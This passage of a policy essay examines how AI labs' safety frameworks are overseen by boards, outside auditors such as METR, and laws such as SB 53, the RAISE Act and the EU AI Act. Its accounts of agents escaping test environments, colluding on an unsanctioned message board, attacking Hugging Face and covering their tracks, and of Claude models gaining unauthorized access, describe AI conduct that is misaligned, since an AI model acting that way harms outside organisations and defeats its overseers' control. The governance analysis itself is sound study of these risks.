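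But Anthropic, which committed the lapses, also decided how serious they were and what to do about them. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, reasoning that the shorter interval made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It also revised its policy on the autonomy tasks and the buffer. Of the four lapses, only the missing techniques led it to change its practice rather than its rules, by tracking such gaps systematically. It concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility" and that it had to track compliance better.

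Each of those changes may have been sensible. A rule that produces rushed tests is a bad rule, and engineers are the people most likely to notice. But a company excusing itself would have made much the same changes, and readers could not tell the difference without someone else's view of the evidence. Admitting the lapses was also easy, since none of them forced Anthropic to withdraw or delay a model. The review is good evidence that insiders can find the facts, but weak evidence on whether they would declare a breach if that meant withdrawing or delaying a major release.

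Anthropic handled an uncertain judgment more cautiously in February 2026. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and meant making "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to describe the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised for models this capable.

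### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the break-in

The Hugging Face incident weakens the claim that insiders see everything. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May agents found an unexpected way to communicate with one another through software on its internal network, and in early July they caused an outage there.

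Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. One OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages in May but did not understand their significance. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI patched the server that the agents had crashed and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

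The company had the information, but it was scattered among people who did not recognize what it meant. A board could have got all of it within a day if it had known what to ask for. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier escapes before the attack. If it did not, its power to stop a release was useless during those weeks. If it did, it has not explained why the tests continued.

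In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned to the job within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

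The crisis came before OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, so the directors were not ruling on a breach of it, but one of their grievances was close to that. Tasha McCauley, a director who left, said in testimony for the 2026 trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the model GPT-4 Turbo, according to trial coverage republished by SarkariForms. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one.

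David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept the alleged conduct if it had occurred, Piedmont Exedra reports. It was not his role to decide whether it had. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

Even if the allegation is false, the crisis shows a limit on a board's power. The directors had undisputed legal authority to remove the chief executive, but they could not make the staff accept their decision. One employee testified that she had seen Altman's return as the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, a view she could hold without thinking the board was wrong about him.

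A finding that a model's release breached the company's framework would be less drastic than dismissing the chief executive, and staff might well support it. Still, directors who remember 2023 have reason to ask for a quiet delay before making a public accusation.

### Directors' financial ties

Critics of letting a company's board judge its own conduct point first to the board's financial interests. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued the foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at $130 billion. Even directors who sit only on the foundation's board therefore oversee an endowment that shrinks if halting a release lowers the company's value.

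Several directors have closer ties. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, when Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. D'Angelo was one of the Safety and Security Committee's original members. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI business partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

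The critics also doubt that the foundation sees oversight as its job. Taylor testified in the Musk trial that the company was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and called the foundation a grantmaking organization. His description fits poorly with a memorandum that puts the Safety and Security Committee under the foundation.

Defenders can reply that financial ties do not determine how directors will act. Altman is the only director who works for the company, and the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions gives the others a legal reason to resist commercial pressure. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the critics themselves called the final deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, chiefly because of this rule.

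The committee has also slowed OpenAI down. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback. A committee that existed only for show would probably not have done this. His testimony is the best evidence that directors can restrain a lab, although OpenAI has not said which models were involved or why the committee acted.

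But a delay is easier for a company to accept than a finding of breach, because it costs some weeks of revenue without requiring anyone to admit fault or give a regulator grounds for a fine. In the 2026 disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers, OpenAI and its spokespeople answered publicly, but the committee published no ruling on either. The mission-only rule is also hard to enforce from outside, because it governs what directors consider, and the public sees their decisions at most.

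When Christiano joined the committee, he wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and other AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee would have to publish its findings and enough evidence for outsiders to check them.

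## The case for an outside auditor

An outside auditor could supply some of the verifiable evidence that Christiano asked for. The auditor would work under a contract with the company, examine records the public cannot see, and report whether the company did what its framework required. The auditor would have no part in the release it examined and, under a good contract, no stake in the company's value. Access to those records would be enough to settle some disputes, such as the one over which model Google was running behind Deep Think.

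Preparing for an outside reader can also make a company search its own records more thoroughly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

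Research on other kinds of audit also supports using an outside auditor. Homewood and colleagues cite findings that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management.

### Six choices in designing a review

Homewood and colleagues set out how a compliance review of a safety framework could work. They have voluntary reviews in mind, so the company itself makes each of the six choices they describe.

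The first step is to choose a reviewer. The candidates are the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, consultancies, specialist AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. The paper rates them on AI expertise, risk management, experience with compliance reviews, reputation and ability to handle secrets. The Big Four score low on AI expertise and high on everything else. Evaluation firms know AI well but have never done compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviewing people, and attorney-client privilege can keep their findings confidential, which appeals more to the company than to the public.

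The company then decides what the reviewer may see. Organization charts and board minutes show how it intends to govern itself. Internal reports and approval emails show whether the intended procedures exist, while staff interviews and walkthroughs show whether people follow them. Technical evidence, such as system logs, test results and the reviewer's own experiments, gives the most confidence but also carries the greatest risk of a leak.

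A reviewer can judge compliance in three ways. The first is to grade each sentence of the framework as written. The second is to check a list of specific controls (policies, processes or technical measures) derived from the framework. The third is to rate each process on a maturity scale, from improvised to continuously improving, and set a target level that counts as compliance. This last method is probably more than a compliance review needs.

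What is published about a review can range from nothing to a detailed report with planned repairs. In the nuclear industry, the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews confidential, though a plant may announce that one took place. If the reviewer finds failures, the company can carry on as before, or delay certain actions until it complies in key areas or in every area. The company may first decide whether it agrees with the findings.

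Finally, the company chooses when to hold reviews, so it can pick a time when it will look good. A fixed schedule prevents that but lets staff behave well just for the review. Reviews triggered by a release or an incident happen when the danger is greatest, but they can delay a launch.

Homewood and colleagues combine these options into three packages, which companies can mix:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
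|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes and similar documents | Those, procedural records and staff interviews | All of these, plus other operational and technical evidence |
| Method | Framework text as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | Overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | Summary, with detailed results for selected outsiders |
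| Response to failures | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The paper describes the first two packages as within reach for a leading company's first review. The minimalist one would provide very little evidence of compliance. A firm with almost no knowledge of frontier AI would read documents about how the company means to behave, so a company could pass with its safeguards switched off. The public would learn only that the firm had read the documents. The comprehensive package is far better, but an annual review could still discover a breach only after the company had replaced the model.

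### Turning one promise into controls

Suppose an auditor had to check Anthropic's promise to keep "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the first version of its screening system. The method of Homewood and colleagues starts with an objective, an outcome that must hold if the company is keeping its promise. Here the objective might be that the current guards are no easier to get past than the originals. The company, or a firm it hires, then lists controls that serve the objective, and the auditor tests a random selection. The controls below are illustrations, not Anthropic's own.

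| Control | Evidence the auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Every product that offers a covered model sends requests through the guards, apart from listed exemptions | A full list of products and their settings, system logs for days the auditor picks, and test requests the auditor sends |
| The company keeps a working copy of the original guards | The stored copy, proof of its date, and a demonstration that it runs |
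| New guards go live only after blocking at least as large a share of attacks as the originals, in every category of attack | The log of changes, test results that predate each change, and a rerun using some attacks the company has not seen |
| A named manager approves each exemption for a trusted user and reconsiders it every six months | The register of exemptions, a sample of customer files, and interviews with the managers |
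| Staff contain each confirmed jailbreak within a stated deadline | Bug bounty reports, repair records, and a retest of old jailbreaks |
| The next Risk Report describes every change to the guards | The log of changes, compared line by line with the report |

Either an engineer or an accountant could work from this list, and most of the answers are yes or no. The sample size matters, though. If one change in twenty had skipped its test, an auditor who checked 20 changes at random would have about a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of missing the problem. Checking 60 changes would reduce that chance to about 5 percent.

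The third control requires the new guards to match the old ones "in every category", which settles whether Anthropic's promise is about the average attack or the worst one. Whoever writes the controls is therefore interpreting the promise, and an auditor who accepts the company's list of controls also accepts the company's interpretation. A careful auditor would report that interpretation along with the results.

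A company that writes controls has to choose an interpretation of its commitments in advance. If OpenAI had written controls for its misalignment safeguards, it would have had to decide whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and it might have noticed the ambiguity much sooner.

A failed control is also not always a breach. If the approval email for a new set of safeguards is missing but the safeguards are clearly stronger than the old ones, Anthropic has kept its promise. The auditor, or someone else, still has to read the original commitment and decide whether Anthropic broke it.

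### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the omissions are that serious. When a review is not required, one happens if the Trust requests it or Anthropic volunteers.

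Anthropic promises reviewers good terms when a review is compulsory. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the report's information and reasoning, any disagreements they have, and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They may not reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to publish, including any concerns about how Anthropic treated them.

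In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund object that the conditions are narrow and that Anthropic will for now be "grading its own homework". Anthropic answers that no well-established organizations exist for this kind of work, and it calls the practice an experiment. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help such organizations develop by committing to work with them.

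Anthropic has obtained several reviews that its policy apparently did not require. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed it again after Anthropic sent a revised version.

A review from May 2026 shows what a candid outsider can add. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because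 other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report in response.

METR examined two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, which is much more control than its policy allows in a compulsory review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

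The work on automated research went deeper, but the public could see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what kinds were missing.

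Access to the private report also let METR compare it with the public one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to the doubling its threshold uses.

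METR said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public text. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report. The compulsory process may soon apply anyway. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic said in the amended prospectus a few days later that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It is debatable whether such a forecast would trigger a review, because the rule concerns reports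 on models that have already crossed the threshold.

All these reviews were about whether Anthropic had assessed its risks well. Anthropic also promises an annual review of procedural compliance, which is closer to an audit of its commitments. But the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result or what it does about any failures.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in outside investigators to examine how its agents had behaved. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the opening of their report, names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. The visit was planned for two days, but they spent six at OpenAI's offices because OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data.

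*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators could not run new tests on the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR took no payment, though OpenAI covered the cost of using its models to analyze the transcripts.

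The investigators established facts that outsiders could not have known. About 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the test was scored. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrow scope. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13, the dates OpenAI had set for the incident. Agents had been using such message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the intrusion, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators did not verify OpenAI's separate report or see it before publication.

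METR published its own findings, but OpenAI could redact them. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers learn more from this statement than they would from unexplained redactions, though they must trust METR's judgment of what was important.

The investigators did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework. Some of their findings, such as how the agents chose their targets and worked together, would help someone else decide whether the models met the Critical threshold. But a compliance review would also have had to examine the safeguards, which the agreement excluded from the investigation. Greenblatt reasonably calls this invited fact-finding an excellent precedent for independent investigation of such incidents, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that OpenAI complied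 with its framework.

METR has also persuaded four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to take part in a single pilot. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside the companies might operate outside their developers' control. The pilot also assessed risk, but it suggests that competitors might accept the same auditor.

### Proposals for deeper audits

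All of these examples can be called "independent", but they range from reading one document to months of work inside a company. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and a co-author of the Homewood paper, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of leading AI companies. In January 2026, he and a large group of co-authors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that could be used to tell such examples apart. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems over a limited time. At the highest level, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

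Readers could use a published level to judge how far to rely on a finding. METR's six days at OpenAI would presumably rank near the bottom, however good the investigators were, because they relied on OpenAI for data and could not look beyond the agreed dates. At the higher levels, an auditor must allow for deception and so needs a way to confirm that the logs are complete, which requires access to the systems that produce them.

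Some legislators want to give private auditors official standing. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and developers' safety practices. Supporters now usually call such bodies independent verification organizations. A certified developer would have had a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by its AI. That would give companies a reason to seek an audit and to keep their certificates. They would also have a strong incentive to seek lenient certifiers, so the state would have to supervise the certifiers closely.

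### Leaks, costs and false assurance

Companies' most obvious worry is about secrets, since a reviewer might learn where security is weak or how a model was trained. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but this covers third parties of every kind, so it is weak evidence about auditors. Two incidents that METR disclosed at its own organization in 2026 are more relevant. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

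Other industries have ways to reduce this risk, such as recording every file a reviewer opens, dividing sensitive material among several people, and keeping the most secret documents in a supervised room. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms examine their security, and the firms sometimes find weaknesses that the company can repair. These precautions work well for documents but less well for a research idea that a reviewer can remember, which seems to be the kind of information Anthropic redacted in November.

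Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A review requires time from managers, engineers and lawyers, as well as a fee for the reviewer. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of computing, at OpenAI's list prices, to study roughly a week of agent activity. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews may be too expensive for some companies, and $400,000 is a lot for a small one, but it is minor for a developer large enough to fall under SB 53's framework requirement.

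The shortage of qualified people is a stronger objection. METR did almost all the work described here, and the same few researchers appear repeatedly. Money may not be the main constraint, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Pairing evaluators with accountants would help, because the accountants could check dates, records and approvals while the evaluators concentrated on the tests. Companies could also encourage new firms to enter the field by promising regular work. Neither measure would produce many experienced auditors within a year.

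The most serious worry is that a favorable report will be wrong and lead people to relax. Auditors may want to keep a large client, which has long been a problem in other industries. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or have a financial interest in a launch. Homewood and colleagues suggest confidential interviews, whistleblower protections, and reviewers who sell the company no other services. They also recommend that reviewers say openly when they lack the information to reach a conclusion.

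METR's record gives some reason to think an outside reviewer can be independent. In May it told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate even though it agreed with the conclusion, which a reviewer eager to please would not have done. But no company has yet faced an outside finding that would force it to withdraw a profitable model, so nobody knows how the company or the reviewer would behave under that pressure.

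### What an auditor cannot compel

An auditor has very few powers beyond those its contract grants. If the company withholds a log, the auditor can ask again, resign, or refuse to give an opinion. It cannot search for documents the company has not mentioned or order an engineer to answer questions under oath. OpenAI's investigators could not extend their inquiry past July 13 on their own authority, even though the compromise had continued.

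An auditor also cannot impose consequences. A company could promise in its contract to delay a release after an adverse finding, but the auditor would have to sue to enforce that promise and would probably lose the client by doing so. Under Homewood and colleagues' scheme, even a company that chooses the comprehensive package decides in advance which actions it will delay, and it can dispute the findings before delaying anything.

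An auditor's main source of power is publicity, if the contract permits it. An auditor who can announce that a company failed a review or refused to hand over records may alarm customers and investors and give a regulator a reason to investigate. Such announcements matter in finance because American securities law requires public companies to file audited accounts, so a company that drops a critical auditor must hire another. SB 53 does not require an outside audit of safety frameworks, so a lab that dislikes its auditor's questions can end the engagement without hiring another.

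## The case for regulators and courts

A government does not need a lab's consent to examine it. The investigators OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face break-in could study only about a week of its agents' activity, because OpenAI had agreed to little more. California's attorney general can demand records from any date relevant to his inquiry. State law lets him issue subpoenas before suing anyone, and if a company refuses, he can ask a judge to order it to comply and to punish further refusal as contempt. Once he has sued, his lawyers can question the company's engineers under oath.

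A public authority also has no commercial reason to go easy on a lab. The lab cannot replace a judge who asks difficult questions, and it contributes to the attorney general's salary only through its taxes. Most of the people a safety framework should protect have no say in the lab's board decisions or its contract with an auditor, but they elect the officials who write and enforce the law.

Courts also protect the accused company. When the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could deny it but had no forum in which to disprove it. In a lawsuit, the state has to make specific allegations and prove them, usually by showing that they are more likely true than not. The company sees the evidence, cross-examines witnesses and can appeal. A ruling in OpenAI's favor would be much more credible than a spokesperson's denial.

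A court's judgment also binds the lab. If a court ruled that "halt further development" meant stopping every training run, OpenAI could no longer act on its own reading of the phrase. Other labs could still act on theirs, at least for a while, because a California trial court's decision binds only the parties to the case. Only a published opinion from a higher court binds the state's other trial courts.

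### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a more demanding bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described the new bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full statute, which is short enough to go through duty by duty.

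Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, the companies above the law's thresholds of $500 million in revenue and 10^26 operations of computing power. Affiliates' revenue and later fine-tuning count toward these thresholds, so a lab cannot avoid the duties by splitting its revenue among affiliates or its computing between training and fine-tuning. Companies that pass only the computing threshold have lighter duties, but they must still publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

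A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risk from models it uses internally, including models that get around its oversight. The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

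The developer then has to comply with what it wrote. Since SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or the safeguards, this duty is about as demanding as the company chooses to make it. The company can also change its framework, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. If a lab loosened a rule on the first of the month, released a model on the tenth and published the change on the thirtieth, the statute doesn't specify which version governed the release. A court would presumably want proof of when the company made the change.

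With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these in its system card. This matters in the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. If OpenAI's statutory framework required it to assess those tiers, a system card without them might be an incomplete report as well as a departure from the framework. OpenAI could answer that the law requires only summaries. For models used internally, developers send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public does not see them.

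Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

This defense covers only statements. Suppose a court treated the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's statutory framework in February 2026 and decided that OpenAI had misread the framework's clause on misalignment safeguards. An honest and reasonable misreading could excuse OpenAI's public statement that it had complied, but not the failure to comply, though it might reduce the penalty.

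**Incidents.** A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
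- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify. It caused no reported injuries, so losing control of the agents would not be enough. The state has a better case under the rule on deception, since the agents tried to cover their tracks, according to BBC reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). But it would have to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI, and that the deception raised the risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes. The definition was wider in an earlier draft of the bill, but legislators narrowed some categories to incidents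 that cause actual harm, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes.

SB 53 gives whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger. In court, the employee only has to show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

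Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. They must send the person who complained a monthly update and share complaints with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a complaint accuses. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, so they would not cover an outside evaluator who noticed a breach. This is a serious omission because METR and a few similar groups do much of the checking.

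Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, makes a banned statement, or fails to publish or report what the law requires. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The law has no rule for counting violations and does not expressly allow courts to stop a release. It also creates no body to inspect developers. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports that developers submit, but no agency has a duty to check on a company that reports nothing.

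Earlier drafts of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators cut both to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry groups opposed it or asked for more changes.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows SB 53 closely, with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish a framework and comply with it. But developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the law creates an AI oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers' fees will fund the office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature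 first passed.

The more interesting difference is the standing office, which can read every lab's framework and notice when a lab drops a commitment. An attorney general has to take staff from other cases to investigate a lab. The office will need people who understand the technology, but it can at least keep them on staff between scandals.

The European Union's AI Act gives public officials much stronger powers. Its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code where necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn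 from the European market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding documents or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The company can then challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

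Safety frameworks enter this system through the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter promise to write a framework, implement it, and give the AI Office access to it and to a report on each model. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. A signatory that ignored its own framework would therefore lose its easiest defense, but it would be violating the Act, not the framework itself.

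Unlike California's law, the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a loss of control or help with weapons. The AI Office can therefore object to a framework that is too weak, even if the company has followed it fully.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
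| Enforcer | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

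The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, so it may not cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release. The Act's enforcement powers were also only four months old in early December 2026, which is little time to build a case and hear the company's defense.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has gone furthest in practice. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in and the testing that led to it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the OpenAI Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee is supposed to oversee the company. The suit, whose claims are still allegations, appears to be the first by a US state over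 the incident.

Bonta's central claim is that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about it. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

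He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, identifies one of these as the Preparedness Framework and reports the state's allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring the framework calls for. OpenAI has conceded that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the July tests. The parties will probably argue over whether the framework required them for those tests.

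Bonta also claims that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The higher figure is strong evidence if OpenAI did supply it, but the count depends heavily on what qualifies as losing control. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into another company might each count as one incident. The gap would matter most if OpenAI had led the public to think its list was complete.

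### A lawsuit that does not cite SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's law on public nuisances, which are substantial and unreasonable interferences with rights that the whole community shares. SB 53 does not appear in the caption or in Bonta's opening summary of the case, and the penalties he seeks are those of the Unfair Competition Law.

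The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, through the Unfair Competition Law. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that this law makes a violation of any other law "independently actionable". The state could argue that OpenAI's practices were unlawful because they breached SB 53, and ask for an injunction, which SB 53 does not itself provide.

There are plausible reasons not to rely on SB 53. The law concerns disasters far larger than the break-in, in which five customer datasets at Hugging Face were accessed. OpenAI's framework under the law applies mainly to models it has released, but the main model in the attack was internal. A judge might have spent months deciding whether SB 53 applied before considering what OpenAI had done.

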